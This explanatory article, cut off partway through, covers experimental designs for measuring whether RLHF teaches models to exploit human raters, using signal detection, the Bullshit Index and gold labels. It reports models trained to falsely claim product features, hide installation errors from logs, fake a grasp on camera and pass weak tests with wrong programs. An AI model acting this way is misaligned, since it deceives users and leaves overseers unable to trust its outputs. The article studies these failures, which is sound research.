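# Experimental designs for measuring exploitation of human feedback

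## How human feedback trains a model and how raters can be exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities they can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as the helpfulness of a reply or the clarity of a summary. People compare or score a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

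Raters, the people who judge a model's answers, work quickly and miss things, so an answer that only looks right to them gets as much reward as one that is right. Training can therefore make a model's wrong answers more likely to win approval, without a matching gain in quality. Researchers call this exploitation of the raters. The term describes an effect of training and doesn't imply that the model intends it.

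### From judgements to a trained model

During pretraining, a language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. Given a quiz question, it may well produce another, because quiz questions in its training text tend to come in lists. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, describes the usual order of those stages. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then tune it on preferences (with RLHF or similar methods that cost less), and then train it on tasks where a program checks the result.

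The preference stage comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and repeats what earns reward, can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead showed a person two clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict the choices, and the robot trained on that network's score. People had to judge less than 1% of the robot's behaviour. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

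Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, carried the recipe over to general instructions, with OpenAI's GPT-3 as the starting model. They hired about 40 contractors as raters and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers by hand, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations (about 13,000 prompts).
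2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. The researchers split each ranking into pairs (nine answers give 36 of them) and trained a reward model on the pairs.
3. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers that scored well. No rater took part in this step.

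The reward model assigns a single score to an answer to a given prompt. It is trained so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one over the other. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The scores summarise raters' choices, and the formula has no term for whether an answer is true.

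In the last step, the researchers also subtracted a penalty that grows as the language model moves further from its starting point, because a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. The reward model's predictions matched the choices of the raters who had trained it 72.4% of the time, and those of raters left out of its training 69.6% of the time. Two raters agreed about 73% of the time, so the reward model predicted an individual rater's choices about as well as another rater would.

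Recent models differ in how they use human feedback. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, keeps an RLHF stage but takes the reward from a ready-made public reward model, so the people whose judgements steer the new model never saw its outputs. Mellum 2 was trained without RLHF. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program could check the answer to every prompt in the reinforcement learning data, so training needed no reward model and avoided the noise one would add. Raters are still necessary for tasks that a program can't check, and their errors are also hardest to notice on those tasks.

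### Three quantities that can come apart

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) named three quantities in this procedure in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the paper's experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, but the names are useful whether or not the experiment is valid.

- R* is the quality that developers want, such as the correctness of an answer. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, which makes it too expensive to use throughout training.
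- R-human is the verdict of individual raters, who typically work against the clock.
- R-train is the score that training rewards, in most cases the output of a reward model.

R-train imitates R-human, and developers hope that R-human tracks R*. Weaknesses in the raters' judgement can therefore pass into the reward, and the reward model adds its own errors.

Whether R-human can be wrong depends on what we think raters are doing. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority, as representatives of the wider population, to decide what a system outputs. If raters have that authority, it is hard to claim that they got an answer wrong. The idea of exploitation is clearest when raters provide evidence, because they can then be wrong about a fact.

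A shopping assistant makes a convenient example. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise customers who could not see the product specifications for themselves. Say that a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and that none of the three sets on offer has it. An honest assistant admits this, and the customer buys nothing and leaves a little disappointed. A dishonest answer names two sets that supposedly qualify, and the customer buys one and leaves happy. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's real benefit as 0 for no purchase, −1 for a purchase that fails the requirement, and a positive number up to 1 for one that meets it. With invented satisfaction ratings, the two conversations compare like this:

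| | Honest answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| R* (real benefit) | 0 | −1 |
| R-human (rating out of 5, given at once) | 3 | 5 |
| R-train (reward model's score) | lower | higher |

A reward model that learns from many such ratings will score the false assurance above the honest but disappointing answer, so training will produce more false assurances. In the experiment, satisfaction climbed steadily while real benefit fell below zero, and the trained model claimed 8K resolution for sets that lacked it. A larger language model played the customers and supplied the training ratings, so the result is better evidence of the incentive than of human gullibility. When the simulated customers learned how the purchase had turned out before giving a rating, benefit and satisfaction rose together. A study with human users also favoured the assistant trained on these later ratings.

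### Fooling the reward model and fooling people

In the shop example, the raters themselves are wrong. Much of the early evidence on RLHF concerns a different failure, in which the reward model is wrong and any person can see the error.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and deliberately over-trained some of them. They varied the strength of the drift penalty, so that some models strayed much further than others, and asked raters to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries. With heavier training, the raters' preference fell below what the reward model predicted, until the reward model tended to favour summaries that people disliked. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-trained model wrote a summary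 that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a crude plea to change some unnamed policy. The reward model scored this summary highly, although a human reader could see at a glance that it was bad.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this failure grows. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised language models against the smaller reward models. The gold score first rose and then fell, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For the simplest method, which samples n answers and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores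 highest, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d measures distance from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on, among other things, the size of the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance.

Gao and colleagues also calculated that if the small reward model's errors were simple random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the predicted score but keep rising. The gold score fell, so such noise cannot be the whole explanation.

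More comparisons raise the achievable gain, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a ceiling on the gain that grows roughly as √(min(log M, K)), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the starting model. Loosening K beyond about log M gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the ceiling by adding data would require raising M to its fourth power, for example from 10,000 comparisons to 10^16. The paper's experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fit the formula closely, but they too used a large reward model in place of people. Both studies therefore describe how far R-train can differ from a stand-in for R-human, and neither can reveal an error that R-train and the stand-in share.

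In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of language models judged a model's solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers, and the panel's verdict served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the panel's score kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed even when the solution was wrong. Using several judges doesn't protect against errors they share. The decline showed only when the solutions were checked against the answer key.

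Human raters have blind spots too. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that accompanied the work of Christiano and colleagues, gives an early report of raters being fooled. The researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and raters judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to hold its empty hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. R-human and R-train rose, but R* did not. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. The post presents the case as an anecdote, with an animation and no error rates, so it shows that raters can be fooled this way but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

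Christiano and colleagues' training method allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answered at random. That assumption suits slips of attention, which favour neither clip. But for the raters who watched the robot hand, the camera angle biased their errors in one direction, and a model can learn to exploit such consistent errors.

A language case from two years later is harder to classify. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a summariser on 60,000 human judgements. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The model had become what the researchers called a "smart copier", and 98% of the sentences in its news summaries came straight from the source. The researchers suspected that some raters checked mainly for copying because it was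 a fast way to ensure accuracy, and they conceded that the raters had not been judging the quality the researchers had in mind. In the researchers' own check, though, 29 of 30 news summaries made only claims that the article supported, compared with 6 of 30 before training. The raters' shortcut led them to reward copying, but unlike the people watching the robot hand, they need not have believed anything false.

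Wen and colleagues give reasons to expect that fooling people is both rarer and more serious than fooling a reward model. A model in training receives R-train and never R-human, so a trick has to work on the reward model and then carry over to people. A trick that fools only the reward model does little harm, because people reject the bad output. When a trick also fools people, the usual safeguard fails, because the person meant to catch the error has approved it.

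### What an approval rate leaves open

Developers commonly judge an RLHF model by asking raters how much they like it. Suppose raters accept or reject 100 answers from a model before training and 100 after. The numbers below are invented, and the two lower rows are alternative outcomes of the same training run.

| | Correct answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval rate |
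|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 45 | 15 | 60% |
| After training: the model improved | 70 | 63 | 9 | 72% |
| After training: raters were misled | 50 | 45 | 27 | 72% |

Someone who has only the raters' verdicts sees approval rise from 60% to 72% either way. Using new raters does not fully resolve this ambiguity. Ouyang and colleagues found that a second group, who had supplied no training data, preferred the trained models to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. This is good evidence that the models were not fitted to the quirks of particular contractors, but not that they avoid exploiting a weakness most people share, such as difficulty judging depth on a flat screen. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose judgements trained it, and Wen and colleagues add that developers who read a few answers themselves may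 miss the same errors.

The two lower rows differ in the number of correct answers, which researchers cannot determine from raters' verdicts alone. They need a second verdict on each answer from a source they have better reason to trust, such as an answer key, a test suite, a known outcome, or a panel of experts with enough time. This second verdict is called the gold label. Without it, researchers cannot distinguish a better model from a more convincing one under any design.

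## Defining exploitation so that it can be measured

Once each answer has a gold label, researchers can count how often the rater's verdict differs from it. The conclusions they can draw depend on what they compare this count with. It helps to separate four claims, each of which attributes more to the model than the one before.

1. A rater missed an error. One wrong answer and one approval establish this, provided the gold label is sound.
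2. Raters miss this model's errors unusually often. Researchers need verdicts on many wrong answers, and a benchmark such as the rate at which similar raters miss another model's errors on similar questions.
3. Training on feedback raised the rate at which raters miss the model's errors. Researchers need to compare the model before and after training, keeping the questions, the raters and their working conditions the same.
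4. The model asserts things that it internally rates as false or unknown. Researchers need a measure of what the model "believes" that is separate from what it tells the user.

Raters are exploited when training a model on their feedback raises the rate at which they miss its errors, without a matching rise in the quality of its answers. A single missed error could be due to a tired rater. A high miss rate isn't enough evidence either, because a model that learned to write from fluent text may make persuasive mistakes before any rater has seen its answers. Wen and colleagues set out to show that training raised the rate. Chandna and colleagues report faults in the training setup, but their partial re-run did not repeat the human study, so it doesn't show how people would judge answers from a model trained without those faults.

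A model can assert claims it rates as false without misleading raters, who may catch every one. It can also mislead raters with mistaken claims that it rates as true.

### Counting verdicts against gold labels

Suppose that raters judge 200 answers, of which half are right. The numbers are invented.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 70 (hit) | 30 (miss) |
| Wrong answer | 40 (false positive) | 60 (correct rejection) |

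Wen and colleagues report four measures, all of which come from a table like this one:

- Correctness is the share of answers that are right (100 of 200, or 50%).
- The approval rate is the share of all answers that raters accept (110 of 200, or 55%).
- The rater error rate is the share of all answers that raters misjudge in either direction (70 of 200, or 35%).
- The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept (40 of 100, or 40%).

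The hit rate, which is the share of right answers that raters accept, is 70% here.

Approval and rater error both depend on the share of answers that are right, even if raters treat right and wrong answers as before. If p is that share, H the hit rate and F the false positive rate, then approval is pH + (1 − p)F, and rater error is p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F. In the example, if p rises from 50% to 80% while H stays the same and F stays at 40%, approval rises from 55% to 64% and rater error falls from 35% to 32%. The false positive rate doesn't depend on p, and it also separates the two models that both reached 72% approval in the earlier invented example. Raters accepted 9 of the improved model's 30 wrong answers (30%, the same rate as before training) and 27 of the misleading model's 50 (54%).

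The false positive rate also has a weakness. It can rise because training removed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones, so Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both models got wrong.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as acceptance. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an answer was correct, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and counted only ratings above 50% as acceptance. If they had also counted ratings of 50%, the hit rate and the false positive rate would both have been at least as high, with the same answers and ratings.

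### Leniency and lost discrimination

A higher false positive rate can mean that raters have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or that they accept more answers whether right or wrong. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* describes the same ambiguity in people who believe false news. People who struggle to tell true from false accept more false stories and reject more true ones, while people who are inclined to believe what they read accept more of both.

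Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the two. It assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of correctness, which may be stronger or weaker. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the rater accepts any answer whose impression exceeds some threshold. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the two acceptance rates are enough to calculate how far apart the curves lie and where the threshold sits:

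d' = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance, in standard deviations, between the averages of the two curves. It is 0 when raters accept right and wrong answers equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative criterion means the rater is lenient.

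In the example, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(40%) is −0.253, so d' is about 0.78. The table compares that baseline with two changes that training might cause. Half the answers are right in every row.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 | 55% |
| Mainly more leniency | 85% | 57% | 0.86 | −0.61 | 71% |
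| Lost discrimination | 70% | 60% | 0.27 | −0.39 | 65% |

The false positive rate rises by a similar amount in both cases, 17 and 20 points. In the first case, raters accept 85% of right answers and 57% of wrong ones, and they distinguish the two about as well as before, or slightly better. In the second, they accept 70% and 60%, and they have lost about two thirds of their sensitivity. They accept right answers exactly as often as before, so the simplest reading is that their threshold did not change and the wrong answers became more convincing. The criterion, c, falls in this case too, which can look like added leniency, because c is measured from the midpoint between the distributions for right and wrong answers, and that midpoint rises as wrong answers become more convincing.

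People can become worse at telling true from false without becoming more lenient. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people who judged headlines under time pressure were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those without it. Estimated sensitivity fell from 1.44 to 1.17.

Some researchers studying false news have made the opposite mistake, taking a change in leniency for a change in discrimination. Bad News is a browser game meant to teach players to recognise misinformation. After playing it, people rated false headlines as less reliable, and researchers took this as a sign that the game worked. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report in *Re-examining the bad news game* that two of them re-analysed the data with signal detection methods. In all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of news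 in general but no better at telling true from false. One of the exceptions had used different headlines before and after the game, so the later set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated that design with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets of headlines for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor leniency changed. A study that reports only how often raters accept wrong answers can be misread in the same way, so it needs to report the hit rate too.

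People aren't always too lenient with AI. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed treating the oversight of AI outputs as a detection task, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to ten datasets in which people received advice from an AI. When the advice contradicted their first judgement, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a d' of about 0.43 and a criterion of about +0.63, so these people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to adopt either. However, they had already formed their own view, and someone rating a long answer under time pressure may not have.

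### Why leniency can still be exploitation

The two acceptance rates are not enough to attribute leniency to the rater and lost discrimination to the model. The rates come out the same whether raters lower their threshold by half a standard deviation or every answer, right or wrong, looks half a standard deviation more convincing. A model could cause the second effect by picking up a confident tone or a tidy layout, even if its raters' standards stayed the same.

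The reward depends on whether raters accept an answer, whatever their reason. In the table's row with more leniency, approval rises by 16 points and raters accept 17 more of every 100 wrong answers, while correctness stays at 50%. This is exploitation, even though d' rises slightly, from 0.78 to 0.86.

More leniency is sometimes sensible, however. In Berger and colleagues' signal detection model, people who are less accurate than the AI get better results by accepting more of its advice. If training had raised correctness from 50% to 80%, a rater would have good reason to become a little more lenient. Researchers therefore need to report correctness alongside the criterion. They also need to show that the leniency came from the answers rather than from fatigue, a change in pay or the knowledge that one model is newer. Having raters judge both models' answers in one mixed session, without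 knowing which model wrote which, rules out most of those explanations.

When raters reject every wrong answer, the false positive rate is 0 and its z-score is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds one half to the count and one to the total, so that 0 of 20 becomes 0.5 of 21, or 2.4%. The paper counts a caught error as a hit, whereas Berger and colleagues count an accepted correct answer as one. Sensitivity is the same under either convention, but the criterion changes sign, so readers comparing studies have to check which convention each one uses.

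Researchers can use raters' confidence scores to check discrimination without assuming equal bell curves. They calculate the hit rate and false positive rate at every possible cut-off and plot one against the other. The area under the curve is 0.5 if raters are guessing and 1 if they discriminate perfectly. Seabrooke and colleagues measured discrimination this way.

### Comparing a model's claims with its beliefs

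Everything so far uses only answers, gold labels and raters' verdicts. To show that a model asserts what it rates as false, researchers also have to estimate its beliefs. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Bullshit Index, taking the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true.

For each statement, the index needs the probability p that the model assigns to the statement being true, and its explicit claim y, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the two:

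r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it asserts, μ₀ is its average belief in those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it asserts. An index near 0 means the model's claims follow its beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated.

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four statements, the index depends on which of them the model asserts.

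| Beliefs in the statements asserted | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| All four | undefined | undefined |

A model that always asserts the opposite of what it believes has the same low index as an honest one, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. Liang and colleagues therefore also check the sign of r. The index also rises when a model becomes more likely to answer yes without any loss of discrimination, as in the third row, so, like the false positive rate, it doesn't separate leniency from lost discrimination. It can't be calculated for a model that always answers yes.

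The researchers tested two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF in a simulated shop. They made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. In one, the assistant's private information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the last it left the feature unspecified. A separate language model then read each reply and recorded whether the assistant had claimed that the feature was present. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

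| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | Claimed it was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed similarly, from 22.3% to 79.1% where the feature was unspecified and from 18.8% to 70.9% where it was absent. The association between what the assistant knew and what it claimed fell from 0.575 to 0.269, as measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

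Liang and colleagues conclude that the trained model became largely indifferent to the truth. Signal detection gives a slightly different picture if we treat the assistant as the judge and compare products that had the feature with those that lacked it. The assistant's sensitivity (d') fell from about 2.3 to 1.5, while its criterion went from almost exactly 0 to −1.2. It still claimed the feature more often when it was there, but most of the change was a much stronger bias toward claiming it.

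The percentages in the table are the strongest part of the evidence, because they don't depend on reading the model's beliefs. Liang and colleagues had written the facts into the prompt, and the untrained model mostly reported them correctly. For the index, they also had to measure the model's belief. They asked it separately whether the product had the feature, told it to answer only "1" for yes or "2" for no, and used the probability it gave to the first token of its reply. By this measure, the trained model claimed features far more often even when its belief in them was low. Liang and colleagues infer that the model was no longer committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them.

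That inference calls for caution for several reasons. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty, and that the index currently suits simple assistant tasks better than mathematics or coding. The belief question offers two answers where the classification of claims offers three, so it has no option for a model that lacks information about a feature. A probability near 0.5 might reflect either ignorance or conflicting evidence.

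Training may also have changed how the model answers the belief question, since that answer is itself a model output. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of language models that judged whether texts were AI-written, argues that post-training changes how models translate their internal representations into answers. If the same is true for product features, part of the rise in the index could come from changed answers to the belief question rather than from changes in the sales talk.

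The index is even harder to interpret when beliefs hardly vary. On a second set of scenarios, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, close to the maximum. But this analysis covered only cases in which the prompt stated a drawback, such as a fund's high risk, and asked whether the assistant disclosed it. If a model believes every such statement, its beliefs are all near 1, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The index would be undefined for an assistant that disclosed every drawback. These scores are therefore weak evidence of indifference to truth, and they can't show an effect of training because there is no earlier version of either model for comparison.

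A model can also mislead without asserting anything it rates as false. In one shop conversation, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, a fine filter for allergens. Before RLHF, the model named the two machines that had one. After RLHF, it recommended a cheaper machine whose filter type was unspecified, saying it "may meet your requirement", and mentioned one of the suitable machines only as a more expensive alternative. Liang and colleagues call this paltering, using true statements to create a false impression. They estimate that paltering in a reply lowered the customer's benefit by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 after it, with other kinds of misleading language held constant. However, a language model decided which replies paltered, and when ten people independently judged each of 30 replies, their agreement was barely better than chance (0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is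 complete agreement).

### Deceptive inflation and the question of intent

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a related failure without referring to the model's beliefs. Its raters see only part of what happens. In the main example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer. The user reads only the log, and the assistant can redirect error messages away from it. If the second of two installations leaves no trace in the log, the assistant may have skipped it, or may have tried it, failed and hidden the error. A user who thinks the assistant is unlikely to hide errors will rate this log above one that shows an error, and training on those ratings teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

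Overestimation error is the amount by which a rater's estimate of a model's performance exceeds its true performance, or zero if the estimate is not too high. A model shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference model if its average overestimation error and the rater's average estimate of its performance are both higher than the reference model's.

Lang and colleagues also define overjustification, in which a model gives up real performance so that the rater underestimates it less. For example, an assistant might print pages of logs that the user doesn't want, to show that it did the work. Suppose the model that looks best to the rater is not truly the best, and the truly best model does not look best. Lang and colleagues prove that the model that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater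 sees, and that the rater supplies unlimited comparisons.

The theorem's reference is the truly best model. An experimenter doesn't have that model, but can use the model from before training instead. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and that acceptance means the rater estimates 1. The average overestimation error is then the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. In the signal detection example, this error is 20% at baseline, 28.5% with more leniency and 30% with lost discrimination. Approval also rises in both cases, so both count as deceptive inflation. This supports treating leniency as a possible form of exploitation.

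Average overestimation can fall while the false positive rate rises. If training raised correctness from 50% to 80% and the false positive rate from 40% to 90%, the share of all answers that were wrong and accepted would fall from 20% to 18%. There would be no deceptive inflation, although a user who met a wrong answer would be much less likely to notice. Researchers can use average overestimation to measure whether raters are worse off overall, and the false positive rate to measure whether they can still catch errors.

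Neither measure requires intent. Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception that describes a pattern of effects: "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. They note that other researchers include intention in the definition. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they study "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it. Liang and colleagues use a model's "effective" intent to mean the outcomes it prioritises, and its "effective" belief to mean how it internally represents reality. They contrast this with other writers' view that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense.

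Researchers can establish exploitation without settling that dispute, because they need only the answers, the gold labels and the raters' verdicts before and after training. Even good evidence that a model asserts what it rates as false would not show intent, because the model may only have learned that "yes" gets a higher score. To argue for intent, researchers would have to show that the model makes the false claim because of how it affects the rater's beliefs. They could test, for instance, whether the model stops making the claim when it is clear that the rater can check it.

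## Tasks with checkable answers

The simplest way to get a gold label is to give the model a task with a known answer. The task should also be too hard for raters to see the answer at a glance but easy enough that they could find it with effort, and the model needs enough information to get it right.

If a model names the wrong capital of France, nearly every rater will notice. The false positive rate is then close to zero before and after training, so the experiment can't detect a model that has become slightly more convincing. By contrast, raters who can't check an answer can only judge it by how it sounds, so they are already poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and training the model can't make them much worse. In the study by Wen and colleagues, raters misjudged 31% of the starting model's programs and 41% to 43% of its answers to reading questions. Random guessing would have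 given 50%, so raters were close to guessing on the reading task even before any training on feedback.

The information given to the model matters because a model asked about a story it hasn't seen can only guess. Training can't make its guesses more accurate, but it can make its arguments for them more persuasive. Approval then rises while accuracy doesn't, and the experiment can't show whether the same would have happened if the model had seen the story. Chandna and colleagues object to the training data in Wen and colleagues' study partly for this reason.

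### Four sources of truth

| Source of the gold label | Example | How a rater could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | QuALITY reading questions | Read the passage | Covers the chosen option, not the argument for it |
| Test suite | APPS programming problems | Run the program on some inputs | Can pass a wrong program |
| Calculation | School mathematics | Redo the working | Recent models make few mistakes |
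| Known outcome | Shop with a hidden product table | Buy the product and see | Customer can't check before rating |

QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens and take perhaps 15 minutes to read. For each question, three to five people with no time limit decided which of four options was correct. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct option and the wrong option with the most votes. Their model had to pick one and argue for it, and raters had three minutes to judge its answer. The gold labels therefore came from people who had more time than the raters. Extra time should make the labels more accurate because all the evidence is in the passage, but untimed readers also make mistakes.

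The answer key shows only which option is correct. A model that picks the right option but supports it with an invented quotation counts as correct, and a rater who spots the quotation and rejects the answer counts as mistaken. A correct guess also counts, and with two options a random guess is correct half the time.

In school mathematics, researchers can calculate the answer instead of asking people for it, so the label for the final number is very reliable, though here too a right answer can follow from faulty working. They can also change the numbers in a problem to make one that no model has seen. The larger drawback is that many school problems are too easy. An adult can redo them in a minute or two, and recent models make so few mistakes on them that researchers would struggle to collect enough wrong answers. Models make more mistakes on harder mathematics, but the raters must be able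 to follow it.

### How wrong programs pass tests

A test suite for a program is a set of inputs with known correct outputs. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) collected 10,000 problems from coding websites, with 131,777 test cases and 232,421 human-written solutions. The 5,000 problems for testing models average 21.2 test cases each, which leaves about five each for the 5,000 training problems. Wen and colleagues, who report a higher average of 34 test cases, counted a program as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

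Raters can also test programs themselves, but with fewer tests than the full suite. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that their raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A rater could therefore miss an error that appears only on an unusual input but that the full suite catches, which is the kind of error a study of exploitation needs.

But even the full suite covers only some of the possible inputs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical competition problem. Someone types a string of letters but presses Backspace in place of some of them, and each press deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must determine whether a second string could be the result. A flawed program might check only that the letters of the second string occur in the right order in the first. It would get three of the four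 examples supplied with the problem right, but fail on "ababa" and "bb", because the two b's occur in order but no use of Backspace leaves them on their own. A suite without such a case would pass the program. Short tests would also pass a program that is too slow, since the problem allows strings of 100,000 letters and a running time of two seconds.

Li and colleagues report that in existing datasets such as APPS, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed every test were wrong. They added generated tests to their own dataset, CodeContests, and reduced the rate to 4%.

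These figures are shares of the programs that pass, whereas a rater's false positive rate is a share of the wrong ones. They therefore depend on the model as well as on the tests. If a share p of a model's programs is right, and the tests pass every right program and a share e of the wrong ones, then wrong programs make up this share of those that pass:

(1 − p)e / [p + (1 − p)e]

If the tests pass 5% of wrong programs, 49% of the passing programs are wrong for a model that is right 5% of the time, compared with only 5% for a model that is right half the time. Li and colleagues report that earlier models solved about 1% to 5% of the problems in existing datasets, so the range of 30% to 60% for the share of passing programs that are wrong may be far too high for a stronger model.

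Weak tests can hide exploitation. In a hypothetical example, a model writes 100 wrong programs before training, and the tests catch 90 of them. Raters accept 30 of those 90 and 9 of the 10 that the tests missed. The raters' actual false positive rate is 39%, but researchers who trust the tests calculate 33%. After training, the model again writes 100 wrong programs, but the tests catch only 70. Raters accept 23 of those 70 and 27 of the 30 that the tests missed, so the actual rate has risen to 50%. The researchers still calculate 33% and count 20 more wrong programs as correct, so they would report a better model and no exploitation. The danger is greatest when the reward itself consists of tests, as in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, where a program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests in the suite.

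Tests can also reject correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of models that make many attempts at each problem, examined 122 CodeContests problems and found 35 with supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. In other cases, the dataset's makers created new tests by altering old ones, and some of the altered inputs broke the problem's rules, for instance by using zero where the description called for a positive number. A rater who accepts a correct program that fails the tests is counted as having missed an error, which inflates the false positive rate.

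Before recruiting raters, researchers can check whether the tests reject correct programs or pass wrong ones. They can run solutions known to be correct through the tests, and examine by hand a sample of the model's programs that passed. They can also choose a stronger test suite. *ARIADNE* (2026), a paper on program generation, uses CodeContests+, which replaces the original tests with validated ones so that fewer wrong programs pass.

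### A shop with a hidden product table

In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, the truth comes from a table that the chatbot can see and the customer can't. Each scenario offers three products in one of ten categories, with a price and eight features for each product. The table lists every feature as present, absent or unspecified. The customer requires one feature and, in some scenarios, also wants the lowest price. The customer's utility, U, is the real benefit from the earlier television example: 0 for no purchase and −1 for one that fails the requirement. For a purchase that meets it, the formula is:

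U = (lowest price of any product that meets the requirement) / (price paid)

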